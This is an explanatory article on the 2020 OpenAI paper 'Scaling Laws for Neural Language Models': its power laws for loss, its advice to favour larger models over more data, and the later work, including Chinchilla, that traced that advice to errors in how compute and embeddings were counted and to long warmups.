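# "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020) and its claims

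## What did the paper measure, and what did it find?

Neural scaling laws are formulas that relate a neural network's error to its size, the amount of data it learns from and the computation used to train it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, which OpenAI published on 23 January 2020, presented an early and influential set for language models. Because training a large model is expensive, the team wanted to know whether a model's performance could be predicted before it was trained. They found that it could, for one measure of performance and over the range of sizes they tested. They also used their formulas to advise putting most of a growing budget into larger models, but that advice has held up less well than the measurements.

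The paper has ten authors, all at OpenAI when they wrote it. Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist who also held a post at Johns Hopkins University, led the research with Sam McCandlish. Tom Henighan contributed the experiments on LSTMs, an older type of network. Tom Brown, Rewon Child, Scott Gray and Alec Radford developed the optimised code for the main models. Jeffrey Wu, Benjamin Chess and Radford developed the text datasets, and Dario Amodei provided guidance throughout. Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Amodei went on to co-found the AI company Anthropic in January 2021.

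### Loss, compute and power laws

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and the models in this paper had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If a model gave probability p to the token that actually followed, its loss on that token is −ln p. The average over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats. With a probability of one tenth, the loss would be 2.3, and guessing uniformly over the whole vocabulary gives 10.8. Chang's lecture slides, *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, also give the formula for perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.3 is a perplexity of about 10, which is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

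Loss is a narrow measure because, as *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou et al., 2025) points out, it depends only on the probability of the correct token and ignores whether a wrong token ranked higher. That ranking determines the output when a program always picks the most likely token. A smooth fall in loss also doesn't guarantee a smooth gain on any particular task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan et al., 2026) reports that performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks, but plateaus or gets worse on others. Kaplan et al. left the link between loss and useful ability for later work.

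The parameters of a model are the numbers that training adjusts. In each training step, the model makes predictions on a batch of text, and an algorithm nudges every parameter in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Each token requires about two arithmetic operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to calculate the adjustment. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens processed.

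A power law has the form y = a·x^b. Multiplying x by a given factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor, so the graph is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If loss follows such a line, a researcher can train a few small models, fit the line to their results and extend it to estimate the loss of a much larger model.

### Earlier measurements

Others had already found power laws in deep learning. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues used roughly 50 years of GPU time at Baidu to measure how error falls with more data in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Error followed a power law in all four. Better architectures lowered the error but did not increase the exponent, which determines how quickly error falls as data grows. For language models the exponents were between 0.06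 and 0.09, much smaller than the 0.5 or 1 that most earlier theory had suggested.

Hestness and colleagues found that the best size for a word-level language model grew as about the 0.7 power of the dataset's size, so data must grow faster than the model, as about the 1.4 power of its size. Kaplan's team found instead that data could grow more slowly than the model, as the 0.74 power of its size, without the model overfitting (learning quirks of its training text that do not carry over to new text). A model eight times larger would need about twenty times the data under the first rule and about five times under the second.

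Kaplan and colleagues mention the disagreement but do not resolve it. It may arise partly because the two groups asked different questions. The Baidu group trained recurrent networks and searched for the model size that best fitted each dataset. The OpenAI group trained Transformers, the architecture behind the GPT models, and asked how much data a model of a given size needs to keep overfitting from noticeably raising its loss.

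Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, came even closer to the OpenAI team's work. They put model size m and data size n into one formula, with error roughly equal to a·n^(−α) + b·m^(−β) + c, where c is the error that scaling can't remove. They also added a correction for models too small to do better than random guessing. To test the formula, they fitted it using only models up to a sixteenth of full size and datasets up to an eighth, then predicted the errors of the larger combinations. The mean deviation was 4.5% on ImageNet (images) and 0.5% on WikiText-103 (Wikipedia text). But their largest language model had 41 million parameters, and their largest text dataset had 100 million words. The OpenAI team covered a much wider range of scale and added a treatment of training time and compute.

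### The experiments

The team trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The text came from WebText2, a collection of web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three "karma", Reddit's score for how much users liked them. WebText2 held 20.3 million documents, or about 23 billion tokens, of which the team set aside 660 million for testing. Some runs used the whole training set, and others used subsets as small as 22 million tokens.

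A standard training run lasted 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each (512 sequences of 1,024 tokens), for a total of 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the dataset. Training a model of 1.5 billion parameters this way takes about 1.2 × 10^21 operations, or 14 PF-days (one PF-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day). The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, rose over the first 3,000 steps and then fell to zero along a cosine curve.

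One choice of definition matters a good deal. A Transformer has an embedding table, which turns each token of the vocabulary into a list of numbers, and further embeddings for the positions in the text. Kaplan and colleagues left both out of their parameter count N. What remains is approximately

N ≈ 12 × (number of layers) × (width)²

where width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. In a large model the omission hardly shows: with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, N is about 1.5 billion, and the vocabulary table would add only 80 million. In a small one it changes everything. A model with 2 layers and a width of 128 has about 390,000 parameters by the formula and some 6.6 million in its embeddings, nearly seventeen times as many.

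The team left embeddings out of its parameter counts because doing so gave a cleaner trend. When it plotted loss against all parameters, models with different numbers of layers fell on different curves, so loss seemed to depend on depth as well as size. Without the embeddings, the curves merged into one, except for models with fewer than two layers or extreme proportions. Rosenfeld's group had also left word embeddings out of its counts. Excluding them is reasonable for this purpose, but it distorts the results for small models, and that distortion later turned out to affect the advice on model size.

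### The three laws

Each of the three main laws describes what happens when one resource is scarce and the others are plentiful. For the parameter law, the team trained models of many sizes on the full dataset to near convergence (the point where further training hardly helps). For the data law, it trained a single model, with 36 layers and a width of 1,280, on subsets of different sizes and ended each run when the loss on the test text stopped falling.

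To derive the compute law, the team found the model size that reached the lowest loss for each compute budget. Most runs had used one fixed batch size, which wastes compute at some stages of training, so the team estimated the minimum compute, C_min, that would have reached the same loss with much smaller batches. This correction changed the law's exponent from 0.057 to 0.050.

| Scarce resource | Law | Doubling it cuts loss by | Increase needed to halve loss |
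| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters, N | L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 5% | about 9,000 times |
| Data, D (tokens) | L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 6% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute, C_min (PF-days) | L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C_min)^0.050 | 3% | about 1,000,000 times |

The last two columns follow from the exponents alone. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. To halve the loss, N must grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.076), or about 9,000. For compute, the factor is 2^(1/0.050) = 2^20, or about a million.

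These are steeply diminishing returns, a phrase Kaplan and colleagues use themselves. The first law predicts a loss of 4.0 nats for a model with 1 million parameters, 3.4 for 10 million, 2.8 for 100 million and 2.4 for 1 billion. Each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by less than the one before. The gains were small but strikingly regular. The team saw no sign of departure from the trends at the upper end, over six orders of magnitude in parameters and eight in compute. The data law was tested over a narrower range, a little over two orders of magnitude.

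As written, the formulas let loss fall to zero, which is impossible because nobody can predict with certainty what a person will write next. Kaplan et al. said that the trend would have to level off, but their formulas have no term for a floor, unlike Rosenfeld's, which includes a constant c. The figure for how much the parameter count must grow to halve the loss is safe enough within the tested range, since it describes the step from about 160,000 parameters to 1.5 billion. Applying it to another halving from there would be an extrapolation.

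The power law fitted the data clearly better than the other curves the team tried, including a logarithm. The team left one-layer models out of the fits for parameters and compute because the compute data has a visible lump where networks go from one layer to two. Chance differences between runs were about 0.02 to 0.05 nats, while doubling the size of a model with a loss of 2.4 should lower its loss by about 0.12 nats, so the trend is well above the noise.

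The individual constants are less reliable. When the team fitted parameters and data together instead of separately, the data exponent rose from 0.095 to 0.103 and its accompanying constant fell from 5.4 × 10^13 to 1.8 × 10^13. The two fits still predict nearly the same loss for a billion tokens, 2.8 and 2.7 nats, because the changes largely cancel. The constants also depend on how text is split into tokens, and the team attached no fundamental meaning to them. Later researchers have mostly kept the power-law form, according to the survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law* (2025). But Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer warn in *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) that the choice of equation, the training setup and the optimisation method can each change the fitted law and the conclusions drawn from it.

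### Shape, architecture and other kinds of text

With N held fixed, varying the model's shape changed the loss by only a few percent. The team tried different depths, widths, numbers of attention heads (the parts of a Transformer that let one token draw on earlier ones) and sizes for the layers between the attention layers. The ratio of width to depth could vary 40-fold with little effect. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model with a width of 1,600.

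By the paper's first law, lowering the loss by 3% takes a model about 1.5 times as large, which adds substantial cost for the largest models, though a 3% difference is negligible compared with the effect of varying model size a million-fold. The finding therefore supports studying scale without first perfecting the design, but it is less reassuring for an engineer choosing the shape of one expensive model.

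The type of network made more difference. LSTMs read text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. They predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers did but fell behind on later ones, where there is more earlier text to use. The team also tried recurrent Transformers, which reuse the same parameters several times. These did slightly better for a given number of parameters but slightly worse for a given amount of compute.

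The team then tested its models on text unlike their training data: two collections of books, English Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a broad scrape of the web. Loss was higher on these than on WebText2, but it fell as models grew, and the gap stayed almost constant. Loss on the new text depended almost entirely on loss on WebText2. A model's depth and how close it was to the end of its training made no difference. This is good evidence that the larger models were not just fitting the peculiarities of pages from popular Reddit links. The tests covered only written text, though, and the team said it did not know which of its results depended on the structure of language and which would hold for images or sound.

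### Fits without a theory

The laws describe data. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no "solid theoretical understanding" of any of the laws, which made it hard to say when to trust them. They compared the laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules. They hoped that someone would find a theory that explains the scaling laws in the way that the behavior of molecules explains the gas law.

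Several groups have since tried to explain the power laws. One common idea is that they come from power laws already present in the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) tested this in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* by training Transformers to predict random walks on graphs, where they could remove any power laws from the correlations in the data. Scaling laws still appeared. But when they trained on progressively simpler imitations of natural language, the exponents shifted steadily, so the data seem to affect how steep a scaling law is, even if power laws in the data are not needed to produce one.

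Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes part of the loss to features interfering with one another inside the model. They interfere because a language model has to represent many more features than its width has room for, and this part of the loss is inversely proportional to the width.

The most direct success is *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), which calculates the data law's exponent from two properties of a text collection: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as they get farther apart, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the preceding context gets longer. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and it matched the results of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models that the team trained on two text collections. The team says no earlier theory could predict the exponents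 for any modern language model on natural text.

That still leaves the laws for parameters and compute, which the OpenAI team had called "especially mysterious". *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives a law for model width in a toy model that predicts each token from the one before it. The derivation uses the fact that a few words are very common and most are rare. The resulting curves closely match experiments on real text, but the toy model is much simpler than a Transformer that predicts from a thousand tokens.

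## Why did it recommend larger models over more data?

The laws in the previous section each describe one scarce resource, but someone planning a training run usually has a fixed amount of compute to divide between model size and training data. Doubling the model's size halves the number of tokens it can process with that compute. To find the best split, Kaplan and colleagues measured how quickly models of different sizes learn.

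### Larger models learn more from each token

Larger models needed fewer training steps and fewer tokens to reach any given loss. The smallest model able to reach a particular loss needed almost 100 times as many tokens as a very large one. Larger models also made better predictions near the start of a passage, which suggests they can pick up patterns from less context.

Greater sample efficiency does not necessarily save compute, because a larger model does more arithmetic on each token. A model 100 times larger that needs one-hundredth as many tokens takes the same amount of compute to train. The larger model saves compute only if the number of tokens needed falls by a greater factor than the model grows, and whether it does depends on the model's size and the target loss.

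A smaller model can make up for poor sample efficiency by training on more data, but Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that it will still miss some of what a larger model learns, even with unlimited data. They trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with new tasks mixed in at controlled frequencies, and only the larger models learned the rare, complex tasks. Their simpler experiments suggest that a small model briefly learns a rare task when an example appears, then loses it as updates for common tasks overwrite the same parameters, while a larger model has room to keep both.

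### How much data prevents overfitting

Kaplan and colleagues combined model size and dataset size in one formula:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

The fitted exponents were α_N = 0.076 and α_D = 0.103, and the constants were N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13. The second term vanishes with unlimited data, which leaves the parameter law, and the formula becomes the data law with unlimited parameters. The team also wanted a formula in which changing the tokenizer would only rescale the loss, and in which the penalty for limited data would shrink in proportion to 1/D when D is large, as sampling noise does. They called the 1/D requirement speculative and relied mainly on the quality of the fit, which was excellent except on the smallest subset, about 20 million tokens, where one pass through the data took only 40 steps.

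The formula shows that making a model larger helps less when data is scarce. With unlimited data, going from 100 million to 1 billion parameters lowers the predicted loss from 2.76 to 2.32 nats. With only a billion tokens, the same increase lowers it from 2.96 to 2.79.

From the formula, the team worked out how much data would keep the penalty down to about 2%, roughly the size of the chance variation between runs:

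D ≥ 5,000 × N^0.74

The paper estimates that the data needed to avoid overfitting grows with model size raised to the power α_N/α_D, or 0.076/0.103 (about 0.74). By this rule, a billion-parameter model needs about 23 billion tokens, which is roughly all of WebText2, the paper's training dataset. Every run used the same amount of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training to limit overfitting). Tuning dropout for each model and dataset might have changed how much data was needed.

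The idea that parameters and data interact has held up well. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study used a simpler formula that adds separate terms for model size and data. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that this formula predicts the loss poorly when a model is very large or very small for its data. Increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the sum of the gains from increasing each alone. Restoring an outer exponent, as in the 2020 formula, reduced the average error in predicting larger models from 1.48% to 0.47% on one set of training runs. However, they let the exponents for parameters and data vary independently and did not test the 2020 formula itself, so their result supports the interaction rather than the exact equation.

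The overfitting rule gives the data a model needs if training continues until the loss on the test text stops falling, however much compute that takes. Kaplan and colleagues noted that following it would not usually make the best use of compute. Their advice on how to spend compute is a separate rule, under which data grows only as about N^0.37, so a model 8 times larger gets 2.2 times the data instead of the 5 times needed to prevent overfitting.

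### Learning curves and batch size

The compute-optimal rule starts from a formula for loss during training, when data is plentiful:

L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (S_c / S)^α_S

Here S is the number of training steps, adjusted to the number the run would have needed with very large batches. The fit gave α_N = 0.077, α_S = 0.76, N_c = 6.5 × 10^13 and S_c = 2,100. The first term is the loss the model would approach with unlimited training, and the second is the extra loss from stopping after S steps.

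For a model with 100 million parameters trained for 10,000 steps, the formula gives a loss of 2.80 + 0.31 = 3.11 nats. Training for ten times as many steps reduces the second term to 0.05, for a loss of 2.86. Training a model ten times larger for the original 10,000 steps reduces the first term to 2.35, for a loss of 2.65. With batches of the same size, either change multiplies the compute by ten, so the larger model is the better use of compute. Earlier in training, when the second term is still large, more steps would lower the loss more. The formula fits poorly at the very beginning of training, and the fit excludes the warmup period, when the learning rate is still rising.

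Steps alone do not determine the cost, because a step can process a small batch of tokens or a large one. Three of the same researchers had studied this choice with OpenAI's Dota team. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, start from the fact that each batch gives only an estimate of the best direction in which to adjust the parameters. With a small batch the estimate is mostly noise, and doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps needed. With a very large batch the estimate is already accurate, and doubling it mostly wastes compute. They described the trade-off as

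(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

where S is the number of steps needed to reach a given loss, E is the number of training examples (here, tokens) processed, and S_min and E_min are the smallest possible values of each. The critical batch size is E_min / S_min. Training at that size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens.

For language models, Kaplan and colleagues found that the critical batch size depended on the loss and not directly on the model's size:

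B_crit = 2 × 10^8 / L^4.8 tokens

The critical batch size, B_crit, is about 0.3 million tokens at a loss of 4 nats, 1 million at 3 nats and 2.5 million at 2.5 nats. The team's standard batch of 524,000 tokens was therefore too large for efficient training at high losses. By their correction, C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit), a run that stopped at 4 nats had used nearly three times the minimum compute, while one that reached 2.5 nats had used only about 20% more than the minimum.

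Later work has complicated the batch-size rule. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and varied model size and the amount of data separately. The critical batch size grew with the amount of data but barely changed with model size when the data was fixed. If it depended only on loss, it should have risen with model size too, since larger models reach a lower loss on the same data. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, points out that the trade-off equation implies that a batch of one makes the best use of data. But in practice, with AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, the best batch size grows with the number of tokens.

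### Dividing the compute budget

The derivation combines the learning-curve formula with the batch-size rule. Since compute is C = 6NBS, the number of steps a budget can pay for is S = C / (6NB). Substituting this into the learning-curve formula gives the loss for any model size at a fixed budget:

L = (N_c / N)^α_N + (6 N B S_c / C)^α_S

A larger N shrinks the first term but enlarges the second, because a larger model can afford fewer steps. The best size is where a small change in N makes no difference to the loss. The batch size B depends only on the loss, so it also stays constant at that point. Setting the derivative to zero gives

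α_N × (first term) = α_S × (second term)

The second term is therefore always α_N/α_S, or about 10%, of the first. Because the two terms keep this ratio, each is proportional to the total loss, and each quantity has to grow by a fixed power as the loss falls:

- N grows as L^(−1/α_N), or about L^(−13.2)
- B grows as L^(−1/α_B), or about L^(−4.8), where α_B = 0.21
- S grows as L^(−1/α_S), or about L^(−1.3)

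To lower the loss by 1%, a developer needs about 13% more parameters, 5% larger batches and 1% more steps. Compute is proportional to the product of the three, so it grows as about L^(−19.2), and model size grows as compute to the power 13.2/19.2, or 0.68. Kaplan and colleagues give 0.71 in the main text. The difference comes from the exponent relating loss to compute, which they print as 0.054 in the main text and 0.052 in the appendix. The rounded values give 0.052.

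The team measured 0.73 directly, from the best model size at each compute budget. The agreement shows that the formula summarises the training runs well, but it isn't an independent test, because both figures come from the same runs.

The measured exponent for how model size grows with compute depended heavily on the batch-size correction. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) report in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that the exponent was 0.88 without the correction. The correction sharply reduces the compute counted for small models but barely changes it for large ones. The same range of model sizes therefore covers a wider range of compute, so model size appears to grow more slowly with compute.

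Porian and colleagues checked the correction by training new models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. With the 2020 paper's fixed batch size, they got an exponent of 0.84 on one collection of web text. When they tuned the batch size and learning rate for each model, but kept the original method of counting compute and the original long warmup, they got 0.72. This is close to the corrected value of 0.73, so the calculated correction had roughly matched the effect of real tuning. The corrected value could still be wrong for other reasons. Chinchilla's exponent was 0.50, and Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the gap to leaving out embedding parameters at small scale.

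The remaining growth in compute goes to data, which grows as C^0.27. Most of that increase goes into larger batches, and very little into additional steps:

| Increase in compute | Parameters (C^0.73) | Tokens (C^0.27) | Batch size (C^0.24) | Steps (C^0.03) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 1.7 times | 1.07 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 5.2 times | 1.2 times |
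| 1 billion times | 3.7 million times | 270 times | 140 times | 1.9 times |

The last column matters because training steps must run one after another, whereas many machines can share the work of a large batch. A developer with enough hardware could train a much larger model without waiting much longer. Kaplan and colleagues thought the number of steps might not need to grow at all.

For a minimum compute of one PF-day, Kaplan et al.'s fits give a model of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, or about 15 tokens per parameter. At 1,000 PF-days, they give about 200 billion parameters and 130 billion tokens, or 0.6 tokens per parameter. "Big models may be more important than big data," the team wrote in their discussion. The 1,000 PF-day estimate was a long extrapolation from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, towards a scale that OpenAI soon reached with GPT-3.

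*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, reports an exponent of about 0.7 for every kind of data tested, including images, video and mathematical problems. This is good evidence that the result was not specific to language, but the follow-up counted compute the same way as the original and also used a long warmup, so it could have the same errors.

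The advice favors larger models because a resource with a higher exponent needs to grow less to achieve the same reduction in loss. The exponent for steps is ten times the exponent for parameters, so a modest increase in steps is enough and most of the budget goes to the model. The advice is therefore compatible with the single-resource laws, even though in those laws doubling the data lowers the loss by more than doubling the parameters does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the apparent conflict to the compute that extra data uses, but extra parameters use compute too, so that can't be the whole explanation.

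How strongly the advice favours larger models over more data depends on which formula is used. If we use the overfitting formula L(N, D) instead, and assume that training uses each token once, the best model size grows only as C^0.58. The team did not fit that formula to single-pass runs, as many of the runs they used repeated their data, but the lower exponent shows how much the 0.73 depends on the learning curves.

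### Stopping before convergence

The 10% ratio in the derivation means that, at the best model size, training should stop while the loss is still about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach. Kaplan and colleagues summarised this as "convergence is inefficient". The last part of training a small model uses a lot of compute for little improvement, and a larger model could have reached the same loss sooner.

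Kaplan et al. compared stopping at 10% above the final loss with the more usual practice of training until the loss is close to final, which they took to mean 2% above it. To reach the same loss, stopping at 10% requires a model 2.7 times larger, but 7.7 times fewer steps and 65% less compute. For example, if batches are very large, the learning-curve formula predicts that a model with about 910 million parameters reaches 2.6 nats in 14,000 steps, while one with about 340 million needs 105,000. The larger model is still far from its final loss at that point.

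### How exact the model size has to be

A developer doesn't have to hit the best model size exactly. A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times that size can reach the same loss with at most 20% more compute. A model at the upper end of that range also needs 45% fewer training steps, which may justify the extra compute for a developer who has many machines and wants to finish training sooner.

Outside the range, the formula predicts that models that are too small need more extra compute than models that are too large. A model half the best size needs about 40% more compute, and one at 0.4 times the best size needs more than twice as much. Below about 0.29 times the best size, a model can't reach the target loss however long it trains. A model five times the best size needs about 80% more compute, although the team warned against relying on the formula for very large models because it doesn't describe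 the start of training well.

These figures count only the compute used for training. Kaplan and colleagues noted in an appendix that a smaller model is useful when the compute used to run it also matters. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model at 0.6 times the compute-optimal size saves 40% on every token it processes after training. If it took 20% more compute to train, those savings would make up the difference after about one and a half times as many tokens as the larger model was trained on. For a widely used model, the size that uses the least compute overall could therefore be well below the compute-optimal size for training.

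## Was the recommendation right?

The recommendation was wrong for the question Kaplan and colleagues asked, which was how to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Two groups later traced most of the error to how Kaplan's team counted compute and trained its small models. The team had already pointed out some of the weaknesses.

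### The team's own warnings

In an appendix, Kaplan and colleagues noted that a short training run might tolerate a higher learning rate than one that continues to convergence, but they had not tested this. This gap is important because they advised training large models and stopping early. They had compared learning-rate schedules and called the choice "mostly irrelevant", but the model they used had only 3 million parameters.

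Kaplan et al. also found that their laws contradict each other at large scale. Under the compute-optimal rule, a run that never repeats data uses about 4 × 10^10 × C^0.26 tokens, with C in PF-days. By the data law, the lowest loss achievable with that many tokens falls only as about C^(−0.03), while by the compute law the loss falls faster, as C^(−0.05). Beyond the compute budget where the two curves cross, the compute law predicts a loss below the data law's limit.

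Kaplan et al. estimated that the crossing was at roughly 10^4 PF-days, 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, and warned that these numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way. The warning was justified, because the rounded constants printed in the paper give about 10^5 PF-days and 1.5 nats.

The obvious reading was that the laws must fail at or before the crossing. Kaplan and colleagues also conjectured that the crossing might be where Transformers reach their best possible performance, having extracted all the reliable information in text. The loss there would then be a rough estimate of the entropy of language, the unpredictability that no model can remove.

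Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that DeepMind described in 2021, took about 6,700 PF-days to train. Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small model, took about 8,300, based on the 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens given in *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026). Developers have trained larger models with well over 10^4 PF-days, and performance has kept improving beyond that point, so the bolder conjecture was wrong about where progress would stop. But the contradiction was a useful warning that the rule allowed too little data.

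### Chinchilla's answer

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Most had more than 500 million parameters, while many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million. The DeepMind team estimated the best split of compute in three ways:

- They trained each model size for four different lengths of time, matching the learning-rate schedule to each length, and found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best model size grew as C^0.50.
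- They fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes at each one, and fitted a parabola to find the size with the lowest loss. The exponent was 0.49.
- They fitted the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to all the final losses. Here E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes. Minimising L for a fixed compute budget gives an exponent of β/(α+β), or 0.46.

An exponent of 0.50 means that the ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every compute budget. That ratio is about 20 by the first method. A model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on 20 billion tokens, and one with 175 billion parameters on 3.7 trillion.

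At one PF-day, Chinchilla's ratio gives about 0.85 billion parameters and 17 billion tokens, close to the 1.3 billion and 20 billion from Kaplan's fits. At 1,000 PF-days, it gives about 27 billion parameters and 540 billion tokens, while the 2020 rule gives 200 billion and 130 billion. The two rules therefore differ much more at the scale where developers wanted to use the advice than at the scale where the OpenAI team had data.

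Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a collection of reasoning and language tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%, with Chinchilla doing worse on only 4 of 62 tasks. Chinchilla also needs about a quarter as much compute per token to run.

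This was only one pair of large models, and the DeepMind team had also changed the optimiser, the tokenizer and the mix of training text, so the better results may not all come from the split of compute. But the team also compared the two rules directly at 10^21 FLOPs, and the model sized by its own rule clearly did better. The team found similar exponents on a second web dataset and on computer code.

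The third method also had an error. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to Chinchilla's data and, as Pearce and Song report, got an exponent of 0.51 instead of 0.46. The original fitting program had averaged its errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made it stop too early. For Gopher's compute budget, the original fit gives 40 billion parameters and about 60 tokens per parameter. The refitted constants give about 72 billion parameters and 18 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods and with the model DeepMind trained.

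The constant E also helps to judge the conjecture about the entropy of language. The original fit put E at 1.69 nats and the refit at 1.82. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) lists other estimates from 1.68 to 2.01 and uses 1.9. The 2020 guess of 1.7 nats was therefore reasonable, although the value depends on the dataset and tokenizer. The guess about compute was much worse. By Chinchilla's formula, a model of the best size trained with 10^4 PF-days would still be 0.15 to 0.23 nats above E, depending on which constants are used.

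### Where the 0.73 came from

Porian and colleagues set out to reproduce the 2020 result and then remove its errors one at a time. They used over 900 training runs on two collections of web text, OpenWebText2 (which resembles the original WebText2) and RefinedWeb. Each row of this table keeps the corrections from the rows above it, except that the last row replaces the decaying learning rate with a constant one.

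| Change | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 setup, no batch-size correction | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the output layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune optimiser settings for each size | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

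The output layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan et al. left this work out of their compute count, probably because the layer shared its parameters with the embedding table. It accounts for about 10% of the compute in the larger models that Porian's group trained and about 90% in the smallest. Leaving it out therefore made small models appear to need much less compute than they did.

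The warmup in the 2020 runs was also too long for many small models. It lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, which is at least as much text as those models should have used for the whole run. They had to keep training to get past the warmup, so the best number of tokens at small budgets came out too high. This made the best number of tokens seem to grow more slowly with compute than it does, and the best model size seem to grow faster. Porian and colleagues fixed this by setting the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of model parameters.

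The final correction was to tune the learning rate, the batch size and the AdamW optimiser's β2 setting separately for each model size. β2 controls how much the optimiser smooths its estimate of the size of recent gradients, and small batches need more smoothing because their gradients are noisier. Shorter warmups and tuned settings lowered the loss a lot for small models and only slightly for large ones. The original training recipe had therefore made small models perform worse than they could have, which exaggerated the benefit of size.

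Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. If a model keeps the same proportions as it grows, its non-embedding parameters increase with the cube of its width, while its embeddings increase only in proportion to the width. They therefore wrote

total parameters = N + ω × N^(1/3)

where N is the non-embedding count and ω is about 47,500 for DeepMind's models. By this formula, embeddings make up half of a model with about 10 million non-embedding parameters.

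They put this relation into Chinchilla's loss formula and simulated training 20 models with between 790 and 1.58 billion non-embedding parameters, the range Kaplan's team had used. When embeddings are excluded, the best model size no longer follows an exact power law, but a straight line fitted to the simulated results on logarithmic axes gives an exponent of 0.74 with Chinchilla's original constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones. A formula with an exponent of about 0.5 can therefore produce a result close to Kaplan's 0.73 if researchers leave out embeddings and study small models.

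They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. Both exponents came from the same training runs, so the way of counting caused the whole difference. These models are too small to show much about large ones, but they fall in the range where leaving out embeddings should distort the exponent most.

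Both groups conclude that Chinchilla's exponent is about right and that the 2020 team's way of counting distorted its results at small scale, but they disagree about how much of the gap this explains. Pearce and Song can account for nearly all of it this way. In Porian's experiments, counting the output layer removes less than half of the difference between 0.84 and 0.50, and warmup and tuning account for most of the rest.

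The two groups disagree partly because they studied different models. Porian's smallest had 5 million parameters, while Pearce and Song's simulation went down to fewer than 1,000, where embeddings make up almost the whole model. Porian's group also started from the raw exponent of 0.88, while Pearce and Song started from the corrected 0.73. With tuned settings but the old counting and warmup, Porian's group got 0.72, so those two errors are enough to explain the corrected figure. The evidence that warmup contributed is strong because Porian's group tested it directly.

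### Was it a learning-rate bug?

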